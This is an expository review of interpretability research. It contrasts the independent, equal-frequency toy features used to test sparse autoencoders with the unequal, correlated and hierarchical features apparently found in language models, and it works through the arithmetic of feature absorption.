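# Independent toy features and correlated, hierarchical real features in superposition research

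## Features, superposition and the usual recipe for toy data

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called an activation. A small language model may use 768 numbers for each word fragment it processes. An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. Interpretability researchers want to know which properties of the text these numbers encode.

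Single neurons, the individual entries in the list, are often poor units for this because many respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, proposed the explanation that most later work starts from. In this explanation, a network represents each feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, if it tolerates some interference, in which one active feature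 makes others look faintly active. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because few of them are then active together.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a trained language model, so researchers cannot check a feature-finding method's results against one. Instead, they can test the method on toy data, for which they invent the features themselves. They give each feature a direction, mix the features into artificial activations and check whether the method recovers the directions. How the invented features fire affects what researchers can learn from the test. The usual recipe makes every feature fire independently and equally often, but features of real text can hardly all behave that way, since a sentence about a dog is always also about an animal.

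### The sparse autoencoder

The method that researchers most often test on toy data is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe it with two equations, given here in lighter notation. An encoder E turns the activation a into a list f of latent values, and a decoder D turns that list back into an approximation â of the activation:

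f = σ(E(a − b) + c)

â = Df + b

Here b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the latent values to zero. Each latent has one row of E, which determines when it fires, and one column of D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared error ‖a − â‖², usually with a further term or rule that keeps the number of active latents small. There are four common ways of doing that:

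- L1: the loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the latent values.
- TopK: σ keeps the k largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest.
- BatchTopK: σ makes the same selection across a whole batch of inputs, so that one input can use more than k latents and another fewer.
- JumpReLU: σ zeroes any latent below a threshold, and the loss penalises the count of active latents directly.

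The L1 penalty favors small values, so the latent values come out too low even when the right latents fire. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) corrects this known bias with an extra fitting step.

These objectives reward accurate reconstruction and few active latents, but none includes a term for the true features. Researchers hope that the description of the data with the fewest active latents will use the true directions. This can fail even in an idealised setting. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an approximate version of the loss has many solutions with zero error, some of which contain none of the true features.

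### The standard generator

The recipe in Elhage and colleagues' paper is short. For each of n features, set the strength xᵢ to zero with probability S, and otherwise draw it uniformly between 0 and 1. Do this separately for every feature. Then add up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ

The number S is the sparsity, 1 − S is each feature's firing frequency, and an average sample has n(1 − S) active features.

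Researchers use this generator in two ways. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress the n strengths into m dimensions and recover them, then examined the directions that training produced. In SAE tests, the experimenter chooses the directions beforehand, typically as random unit vectors, and gives the SAE only the resulting activations.

A sample small enough to do by hand has three features in two dimensions, with directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Let S be 0.8, so that each feature fires on a fifth of samples. Suppose the draw gives feature 1 a strength of 0.9 and feature 2 a strength of 0.4, and leaves feature 3 at zero. The activation is

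0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.70, 0.35).

The simplest way to read a feature back is to take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. That gives 0.70 for feature 1, −0.05 for feature 2 and −0.65 for feature 3. Feature 2 was present at 0.4, but interference from feature 1 hid it. If feature 1 had fired alone at 0.9, the three readings would have been 0.9, −0.45 and −0.45, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, would have recovered all three values exactly. In this arrangement, superposition causes no error after the ReLU when one feature is active, but it does when two are.

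We can calculate how often features fire together by multiplying their probabilities. No feature fires on 51.2 percent of samples, exactly one on 38.4 percent, two on 9.6 percent and all three on 0.8 percent. With S at 0.99, two or more features fire together on only about 0.03 percent of samples, so the damage nearly disappears. This multiplication is valid only because the features are independent. Suppose feature 2 can fire only when feature 1 does, and does so half the time. Feature 2 then fires on 10 percent of samples, always together with feature 1. Independent features with the same two frequencies would fire together on only 2 percent.

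### What the recipe assumes, and why people accept it

Elhage and colleagues list three major assumptions behind their synthetic data: features are sparse, there are more of them than neurons, and they differ in importance (a weight on each feature's error in the loss). They don't list independence or equal frequency, but their sampling rule makes the features independent. Their definition also allows each feature its own sparsity Sᵢ, but in practice they focus on the case where all the Sᵢ are the same, which makes the features equally frequent. In a note in the web version, they call the uniform distribution of feature strengths arbitrary and say that an exponential or a power law would also be very natural.

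Independence makes the mathematics tractable. If features fire independently at one shared rate, the probability that a given set of k features is active and all the others silent is (1 − S)ᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ. Elhage and colleagues used this to sort the loss by the number of active features:

L = (1 − S)ⁿLₙ + … + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + SⁿL₀

As S approaches 1, the last two terms dominate. L₀, the loss on an empty input, only penalizes positive offsets, so L₁, the loss on inputs with a single active feature, is the more interesting term. It consists of a benefit from representing each feature and a penalty for its interference with the others, and one can study both without considering combinations of features.

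Tang and colleagues bound the error of this shortcut. They replace the true loss with a sum over features firing one at a time, and show that the two differ by at most n²C(1 − S)² when 1 − S is at most 1/n, where C is the largest loss on any input. The factor (1 − S)² is the probability that two independent features fire together. A child feature fires only when its parent does, so the probability that both fire is the child's firing probability, without the square. The reason for ignoring combinations therefore does not apply to nested features.

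In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) also relied on independence to work out how wide a network must be before it represents every feature instead of dropping some. When features are independent and equally frequent, the number of active features follows a binomial distribution, and their summed interference is close to Gaussian. From this, they derived a critical width that grows as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features, and their trained networks agreed with it.

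Giving all features the same firing frequency leaves the experimenter only one frequency to vary. Elhage and colleagues call the case of identical features "much easier to reason about than the non-uniform case". It also makes the features interchangeable, which is why their trained networks arrange them in regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied the shared frequency to test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to tiny malicious changes in their input. They trained 30 toy networks with firing frequencies from 1.0 down to 0.1, confirmed that superposition rose as frequency fell, and measured each network's vulnerability. They point out that nobody can measure superposition exactly in a real model, because that requires knowing the true features.

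Independent features can't form a hierarchy, but I treat hierarchy separately because features can be correlated without being nested. "Rain" and "umbrella" tend to occur together but also occur alone, whereas "dog" never occurs without "animal". Nesting in particular gives rise to feature absorption, in which a general feature's latent fails to activate on some of its more specific cases.

An experimenter who leaves out hierarchy doesn't have to decide how many feature trees to include, how deep they go, whether sibling features can be active together, or whether a child feature's strength depends on its parent's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso complain that earlier toy models with correlations or hierarchy each had their own design, so nobody could compare SAE variants across them. With the usual recipe, two groups that choose the same n, m and S run nearly the same experiment.

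"Toy Models of Superposition" introduced the recipe as a simplification of real networks. The paper expects superposition in practice to be non-uniform, says that correlations between features seem essential for understanding it, and includes some first experiments with correlated features.

### Current use and early exceptions

The recipe is still a default four years later. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) first tests its method, which splits a network's weights rather than its activations into simple parts, on Elhage and colleagues' toy network. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (September 2026) uses the same network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) draws feature strengths uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives all features the same sparsity. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) changes the recipe slightly by zeroing any strength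 that does not exceed S, so a feature still fires with probability 1 − S, but only at strengths above S.

Choi and colleagues test SAEs starting from a baseline that selects features "independently with equal probability", which they describe as a common assumption in sparse coding theory. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a setting in which all features share one firing probability. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) departs slightly from independence. It makes exactly 5 of 100 features active on each sample, so once one feature has fired, the chance that any other fires drops from 5 percent to about 4 percent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trace independent sampling to the Bernoulli-Gaussian model in dictionary-learning theory, which predates the interest in language models. In that model, a weighted coin flip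 determines whether a feature is active and a Gaussian draw sets its strength.

They also say that toy experiments typically have fewer than 10 features. This criticism is less fair, because Elhage and colleagues used 400 in their uniform experiments and Guo and colleagues used 10,000. It is easy to add more features to the recipe, or to give them unequal frequencies, which takes only one more parameter. Guo and colleagues, Choi and colleagues and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* all vary frequency, but none of the three adds dependence between features, which is harder.

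Even early on, not everyone used this recipe. Three months after Elhage and colleagues' paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report that did much to start the use of SAEs on language models. They wanted toy data that resembled neural data, so they tried to include both unequal frequencies and correlations. They drew a sample from a multivariate Gaussian with a random covariance matrix and converted each entry to its percentile, a number between 0 and 1. They multiplied each percentile by a factor that decayed exponentially with the feature's index, then rescaled the results so that the right number of features would be active on average. They used these values as firing probabilities, with a separate random draw to decide whether each feature fired. An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered the planted directions almost completely,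 which slightly surprised them, over a wide range of penalty strengths and with dictionaries from one to eight times the number of planted features.

The frequencies in these data were clearly unequal. The correlation is more doubtful, because the procedure correlates the features' probabilities, not their firings. The report describes taking "a single sample" from the Gaussian. If one draw served for the whole dataset, the probabilities were constants and the features fired independently. If every activation had its own draw, the features were correlated, but only weakly. Even two features whose percentiles were always equal would, before the rescaling, fire together only a third more often than chance, because the average square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, while the square of its average is 1/4. By comparison, a child feature whose parent is present on 5 percent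 of inputs fires together with that parent 20 times as often as chance. The success of this early test is therefore weak evidence that SAEs cope with correlated features, and no evidence about nested ones. The Conjecture team noticed that a small language model gave results unlike the toy ones, and planned to find out which changes to the toy data would remove the difference.

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, followed this example with a cruder form of dependence. They divided 512 features into 12 groups and made a feature's frequency decay exponentially with its index. They say they drew three active features from a randomly chosen group, which would make features in the same group co-occur strongly. But they also give the total number of active features as 36, which fits drawing three from every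 group. In that case, one feature being active would make others in its group less likely to be active.

| Work | Planted features and dimensions | How features fire |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | 400 in 30 (uniform experiments) | Independent, equal frequency |
| Conjecture | 512 in 256 | Decaying frequency, correlated probabilities |
| Marks and colleagues | 512 in 256 | Decaying frequency, drawn by group |
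| Gorton and Lewis | 100 in 20 | Independent, equal frequency |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 5 in 2 and 40 in 10 | As in Elhage and colleagues |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 in 100 | Equal frequency, then widely varying |
| Guo and colleagues | 10,000 in a varying number | Independent, equal frequency, then a power law |
| Choi and colleagues | 3,072 in 768 (baseline) | Independent, equal frequency, then a power law |

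### Scoring recovery

An SAE can reconstruct activations well but recover the planted features poorly, as the Conjecture team observed when the L1 penalty was too small. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance of the activations. With toy data, the experimenter can score recovery more directly, because they know the features' directions and firings.

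The basic ingredient is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For each planted direction dᵢ, one can look for the latent whose decoder direction wⱼ is most similar, and average these maxima over all N planted features. The Conjecture report introduced this as mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)

Bushnaq and colleagues report an MMCS of 1.000 for their method on both of their basic toy networks, which means it recovered every direction perfectly. Low scores are harder to interpret, because with many latents, one will lie fairly close to any given direction by chance. In the 100-dimensional setting of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 3,200 random latents would give an MMCS of roughly a third.

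MMCS can also count one latent for several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). An algorithm pairs latents one to one with planted features to maximize the total similarity, and MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity over the pairs. For example, an SAE might have two latents for two planted features at right angles, with one latent exactly halfway between the features and the other at right angles to both. The halfway latent has a similarity of 0.71 with each feature, so MMCS is 0.71. MCC counts that latent only once, so it is 0.35. The difference matters when an SAE blends features.

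Choi and colleagues, however, use MCC to mean mean coefficient correlation, which compares the strengths that the SAE assigns with the planted strengths. They call their score for directions decoder cosine similarity. The two scores should be kept separate because they can differ considerably. On their baseline data, with independent features of equal frequency, a standard ReLU SAE scored 0.983 for directions but only 0.833 for strengths. When they kept the learned directions and optimised the strengths afresh for each sample, the strength score rose to 0.975, which shows that most of the error lay in the encoder.

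A third kind of score treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature it most resembles. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If "animal" is present on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 80 of those and nowhere else, precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. A latent that does not fire when the animal is a dog produces this pattern, which a score that only compares directions could miss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average F1 over latents, so a planted feature that no latent resembles does not lower the score.

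## How features fire in trained language models

Most researchers studying how features fire in trained models have used SAE latents as stand-ins, counting how often each latent fires and which ones fire together. The best-known work on hierarchy instead examines a model's fixed vectors for the words in its vocabulary.

### Firing rates

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small one-layer language model that Anthropic had trained on The Pile, a public text collection. They trained SAEs of many sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 8 billion activations of the layer's 512 neurons. For each latent, they calculated the fraction of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) on which it fired.

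Many of the histograms of these fractions had two peaks, near 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, and in at least one SAE the upper peak seemed to have a further part near 10⁻³. If features were equally frequent and the SAE found them, the fractions would form one narrow peak. Over 8 billion tokens, a latent at 10⁻⁷ fires about 800 times and a latent at 10⁻³ about 8 million times.

The lowest peak probably shouldn't count. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost all the latents in the upper group but almost none of those near 10⁻⁷, which they attribute to how the SAE trains. A replication published with the paper complicates this explanation. More than half of its latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. That direction also appeared with other random seeds, which suggests that it reflects something in the model. Even then, thousands of latents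 would be detecting the same thing rather than thousands of rare features. Without the lowest peak, typical firing rates still differ by a factor of about 100.

The true spread is probably wider, because SAEs miss rare features. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer latents as they made the SAE larger, and concluded that they had not found all the features of even this tiny model. SAEs also miss features in much larger models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 percent of them. (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* points out that only 12 million of those 34 million latents ever fired.) Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it came up in text. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training data almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. The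 SAE's training text closely resembled the model's own, so it is unclear whether rare concepts were missing from the SAE alone or also from the model. The model's ability to list every borough suggests that they were missing only from the SAE.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom noticed that a small subset of SAE latents fired on very many tokens in GPT2-Small, an early OpenAI model. They compared SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents and found that the number active on a token levelled off at around 30. The average firing rate therefore depends on the SAE's width, even for the same model, which makes it hard to copy real firing rates into a generator. With 30 active latents, the average rate is 0.12 percent in an SAE with 24,576 latents and 0.06 percent in one twice as wide.

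How often a latent appears to fire also depends on the threshold for counting it as active. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU with a separately learned threshold for each latent, so training partly determines the measured frequency. Researchers then add their own cutoffs. For example, Clarke and colleagues ignored activations below 1.5 in GPT2-Small. These choices could easily change the exponent of a power law fitted to the latents, though none could plausibly turn equal frequencies into a hundredfold spread.

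### Which latents fire together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether SAE latents that tend to fire together also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile through Gemma-2-2b and recorded when each of the roughly 16,000 latents in a layer-12 Gemma Scope SAE fired. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens, then grouped the latents by co-occurrence alone. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

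They then grouped the latents a second time, by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how far the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. A classifier also predicted a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction better than from a random direction, by 74 standard deviations. These figures show that the link exists, but not that it is strong, since even a weak link can be this significant with 16,000 latents. The usual recipe chooses directions at random, so it has no such link.

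The 256-token block is also a long window for testing independence. The SAE had 41 active latents per token on average, so the average firing rate was about 0.25 percent. A latent firing at that rate independently on each token would fire at least once in 47 percent of blocks. Co-occurrence within a block mostly reflects the document's topic. A toy data generator produces one activation at a time, so the relevant test is whether features are active together on a single token.

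Clarke and colleagues measured how often pairs of SAE latents fire together in GPT2-Small, using about 2 million tokens, and in Gemma-2-2b. They compared each pair's observed rate of joint firing with the product of the two latents' firing rates, which is the rate expected if they were independent. The observed rates were more spread out than the predicted ones, with many pairs firing together much less often than predicted and some more often. The excess shrank as the SAEs got wider. They concluded that most latents are independent and that a small fraction form clusters. According to *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, the abstract of a talk on this line of work, latents in large SAEs still co-occur more than chance, though less often than in small ones.

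I would put little weight on the claim that most latents are independent. In the widest GPT2-Small SAE, two independent latents with the average firing rate of 0.06 percent should fire together about 0.8 times in 2 million tokens. A count of zero or one is therefore almost no evidence of whether such a pair is independent, and the evidence is even weaker for rarer latents. The number of latents outside any cluster also depends on the chosen cutoff, because Clarke and colleagues deleted weak links until the largest cluster had at most 200 members.

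The choice of co-occurrence measure also matters, particularly for nested features. Suppose a parent feature is active on 10 percent of tokens and its child on 1 percent, and the child is active only when the parent is. The table compares this pair with two independent features that have the same frequencies.

| Measure | Nested pair | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Joint firing rate divided by the rate expected by chance | 10 | 1 |
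| Overlap coefficient (joint firings divided by firings of the rarer feature) | 1 | 0.10 |
| Phi coefficient (the correlation between two on/off variables) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity (joint firings divided by tokens on which either fires) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Li and colleagues tried several measures and got their best results with phi. Clarke and colleagues built their clusters from Jaccard similarity, partly to play down cases in which one latent's firings contain another's. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a perfectly nested pair can score just 0.10 and easily drop out of the clusters. If nested pairs were missing from such clusters, that would not be evidence that they are rare.

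Some of the clusters are easy to understand. In Gemma-2-2b, one latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of", and both fire on "many of". In GPT2-Small, latents for different senses of "how" fire together when the sense is ambiguous. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) sorted latents by the part of speech they respond to and found that adjective latents co-activate strongly with noun latents, as one would expect since adjectives modify nouns. Verb and noun latents overlap on words that can be either.

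### Hierarchy in word vectors

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for hierarchy without using an SAE. A language model scores each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a fixed vector for that token, called the unembedding vector. Park and colleagues worked with these vectors. They first subtracted the mean μ and rescaled the result with the covariance matrix Σ, so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

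g = Σ^(−1/2)(γ − μ)

Here γ is a token's original unembedding vector and g is the vector after this processing step, known as whitening. Next they collected words for each concept, such as "beaver", "panther" and "llama" for "mammal", and estimated one direction for the concept using linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. They set the length of the concept vector ℓ to the average projection of the concept's words onto that direction.

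Their prediction about hierarchy comes from what such a vector ought to do. Pushing a model's activation from "bird" towards "mammal" should change which kind of animal the next word names, without changing the probability that it names an animal at all. From this they derived that the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is at right angles to the parent's:

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

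In two dimensions, "animal" could be (1, 0) and "mammal" (1, 0.8). The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular component. A toy generator produces the same arrangement if it has two perpendicular features and the child feature fires only when the parent does.

Park and colleagues estimated vectors in Gemma for 957 concepts from WordNet, a hand-built database that places English words under the broader categories they belong to. In a conference presentation of the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) showed that cosine similarities between concept vectors in Gemma-2B followed the distances between the concepts in the WordNet tree, while similarities between shuffled vectors did not. The published version (2025) adds LLaMA-3.

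*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges these results by running Park and colleagues' own code on concepts that should not have this geometry. Words for joy were almost perpendicular to the vector for sadness, though one would expect them to point the opposite way. Groups of random words behaved like real categories. An earlier version, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, lists one such group, which includes "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". Even untrained unembedding vectors showed the pattern.

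This is partly because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.02. Whitening brings the token vectors even closer to perpendicular. A small example, adapted from one in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, shows why this is enough. Suppose three tokens have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and we group them into an arbitrary category. The category's vector is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Its dot product with the first token is ⅓, and its dot product with itself is also ⅓, so the difference between the token and the category is exactly perpendicular to the category. The prediction therefore holds even though the hierarchy is meaningless.

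A shuffled control doesn't fully answer this. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) repeated the test on Gemma 2B and confirmed that true parents give cosines close to zero, while randomly reassigned parents do not. But the made-up category would pass this control too. The vector of a fourth token from outside the category has a dot product of 0 with the category's vector, so the difference between the two vectors is not perpendicular to the category's vector. The test detects whether the child's words are among the parent's words, and the experimenter's word lists guarantee that they are.

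Nava and Wyart's main result gives better evidence that the hierarchy is really in the vectors. They predicted that if words closer in WordNet appear near one another in text more often, the directions along which the word vectors vary most should separate broad branches first and finer branches later. Gemma's vectors did this for a small tree of organisms. After an initial direction that all the words shared, the next separated plants from animals, and the following two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. Across many trees of 15 words each, the vectors matched the prediction much better than they did when the words were shuffled, with or without whitening, so a random list of words would not pass this test. Vectors built from word counts alone have the same geometry, so Nava and Wyart argue that language models need no special mechanism for hierarchy to produce it.

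Studies of labelled concepts also find evidence of hierarchy. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimated directions for attributes and inferred that one concept is a kind of another if it projects strongly onto the other's attributes. Checked against WordNet, these inferences reached F1 scores of up to 77.1 out of 100 for animals in LLaMA, higher than those from random directions or simple averages. Park and colleagues' method handles only single-token concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchy to multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth", whose parent concept is "baseball player". It maps a concept's representation in an earlier layer to its parent's in a later one.

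Unembedding vectors are the same for every input, so the results from Park and colleagues and from Nava and Wyart cannot show how often a parent feature is active when its child is. The results support the idea that "mammal" contains "animal" geometrically, but they don't show whether a model activates an "animal" feature each time it reads about a dog.

### The circularity

The firing statistics of SAE latents depend on the SAE as well as the model. An SAE is trained to use few latents, so when "dog" always comes with "animal", it can use one fewer by having the dog latent write both directions. *Broken Latents* describes this in a toy model where one planted feature fires only when another does, and the decoder of the dependent feature's latent ends up with a mixture of both directions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that SAEs also split hierarchical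 features unreliably in language models.

The effect on co-occurrence statistics can be drastic. In the nested pair from the table, the parent is present on 10 percent of tokens and the child on 1 percent. If the child's latent always fires in place of the parent's on that 1 percent, the parent's latent fires only on the other 9 percent, and the phi coefficient falls from 0.30 to −0.03. Someone who measured only the latents would conclude that the two features are almost independent and occur together slightly less often than chance, even though the child implies the parent. This could explain some of the pairs that Clarke and colleagues saw firing together less often than chance, while others could be mutually exclusive features.

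Bricken and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. Their latent for Arabic script did not fire on five random examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another latent specific to Arabic script did. Counts for the main latent therefore understate how often Arabic script is present, and a table of joint firings would make the two latents look like alternatives.

SAEs can also create co-occurrence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAEs cover a single curved structure with many local, partly redundant latents. Neighbouring latents may then fire together because they represent the same thing. This could explain why the latents for "some of" and "all of" fire on "many of", if the model represents quantity on a continuous scale. In the replication of Bricken and colleagues' work, nearly all the ultra-rare latents shared an encoder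 direction, and one input set off 95 percent of them at once, which doesn't show that many distinct rare features are correlated.

The geometry of latents can also be misleading. If the latents for "dog" and "cat" have each absorbed part of the "animal" direction, their decoder directions are more alike than those of the underlying features, and they are also likely to fire in the same documents. This could account for some of the link that Li and colleagues found between firing together and having similar directions. Latents also depend on the training objective. *MetaSAEs* (2026) added a penalty meant to produce latents that do not break down into simpler ones. The new SAE had separate latents for a sudden flash and Adobe Flash, which shared one latent in an ordinary SAE. Each separate latent necessarily fires less often than one covering both senses.

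### Evidence that needs no SAE

Word frequencies can be counted directly from text. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the nth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the thousandth word is about a thousand times rarer than the first. Li and colleagues note that many latents in Gemma's early layers correspond to a single token. If the model itself has features like these, their frequencies are as unequal as the tokens'. Bricken and colleagues used character codes to measure how common Arabic script was, and found that it made up 0.13 percent of their training tokens. In a mostly English collection, a property such as "this text is in English" must be hundreds of times more common than Arabic script.

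Nava and Wyart provide similar evidence about dependence. If Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of two words and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding them near each other, their measure is

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is zero when the words are independent. They used nouns that have a single token in Gemma's vocabulary and an unambiguous place in WordNet. On average, M fell with the distance d between two words in the tree, approximately as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d). Converted back to ratios, this means that a word and its parent appear near each other about 1.8 times as often as chance, two siblings about 1.2 times and two cousins almost exactly as often as chance.

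These ratios show that independence fails, but they shouldn't be used directly in a generator. A writer who mentions a dog has little reason to add the word "animal", even though the text is about an animal. Word counts can therefore miss most of the dependence between nested features, which may fire together 10 or 20 times as often as they would by chance. Dependence can also be negative, most clearly for scripts, since a character in Arabic script is never also in Korean.

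Researchers could also count joint firings of neurons instead of SAE latents, which would avoid the pressure that SAE training puts on nested features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as SAE latents. But one MLP neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so its firings would mix the statistics of all four.

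Unequal frequency is the best established of the three ways real features depart from the toy recipe. Counts from text and from SAE latents both show it, and the differences are too large for thresholds or SAE width to explain, though the exact distribution remains unknown. Features are almost certainly correlated too, but researchers have measured the strength of correlation only between words, which misses a lot, or between latents, where SAE training can raise or lower it. Concepts are certainly hierarchical, since every dog is an animal, but of the three departures, hierarchy has the least direct evidence in which features a model activates together, and SAE latents are least reliable as evidence for it.

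## Theory of why a sparsity objective merges nested features

SAE latents are poor evidence about hierarchy partly because the training objective rewards an SAE for merging a parent feature into its children. Simple arithmetic explains this reward and why it is rarely visible in toy data with independent features.

### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a small SAE has one latent that fires on every mention of an animal. A larger SAE trained on the same activations may replace it with separate latents for dogs, cats, birds and so on. This replacement, called feature splitting, does little harm because someone who wants to detect animals can combine the specific latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats each latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. Splitting then means the broad latent's set is roughly the union of several narrower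 sets that barely overlap.

In feature absorption, a parent concept's latent fails to fire on part of a child concept. For example, the larger SAE still has a latent that looks like "animal", but that fires on cats, birds and horses but not on dogs. On dogs, only the dog latent fires, and its decoder direction includes the "animal" direction, so the reconstruction loses nothing. Chanin and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, regard it as a harmful form of splitting. Someone who inspects the inputs that activate the "animal" latent will see only animals and has no reason to suspect that dogs are missing.

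Feature hedging also mixes features. Absorption comes from the sparsity objective, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso attribute hedging to the reconstruction loss in SAEs with too few latents.

### The saving from merging a nested pair

Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors giving the directions of a parent and a child feature. Suppose the parent is present on 20 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent, always together with the parent. Each has strength 1 when present. Ignoring other features, the activation is p on 15 percent of inputs, p + c on 5 percent, and zero on the rest.

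One possible SAE has one latent for each true direction. Another keeps the parent's latent but points the child's latent along the unit vector (p + c)/√2. When both features are present, this merged latent can reconstruct p + c by itself, so the parent's latent stays inactive.

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents | Merged child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 15% | Parent latent at 1 | Parent latent at 1 |
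| Parent and child | 5% | Both latents at 1 | Merged latent at 1.41 |
| Expected L0 | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Expected L1 cost | | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the sparsity term alone decides between them, and it favours the merged one.

No other dictionary can reconstruct these data exactly with fewer active latents than the merged one, because every nonzero activation needs at least one active latent and the merged dictionary never uses more than one. A similar argument works for L1. If all decoder directions have length 1, the triangle inequality implies that the latent values in an exact reconstruction must add up to at least the length of the activation. The merged dictionary reaches this minimum on every input. The true directions therefore have a higher loss than the merged ones for any positive sparsity coefficient.

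Explained variance is 1 for both SAEs, but their recovery scores differ. In the merged SAE, the parent's latent fires on 15 of every 20 inputs that contain the parent, which gives a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. The merged latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the child's direction, so the MCC falls from 1 to 0.85.

The same arithmetic connects absorption to splitting. Suppose the parent is active on 20 percent of inputs, made up of four children at 5 percent each that never occur together. With five separate latents, the expected L0 is 0.40. Each child latent that takes over the parent's direction lowers it by 0.05. Once all four do, L0 is 0.20, the parent's latent never fires, and the result is an ordinary split. If only some of the parent's cases have a child latent to take them over, the parent's latent still fires on the rest, and the result is absorption.

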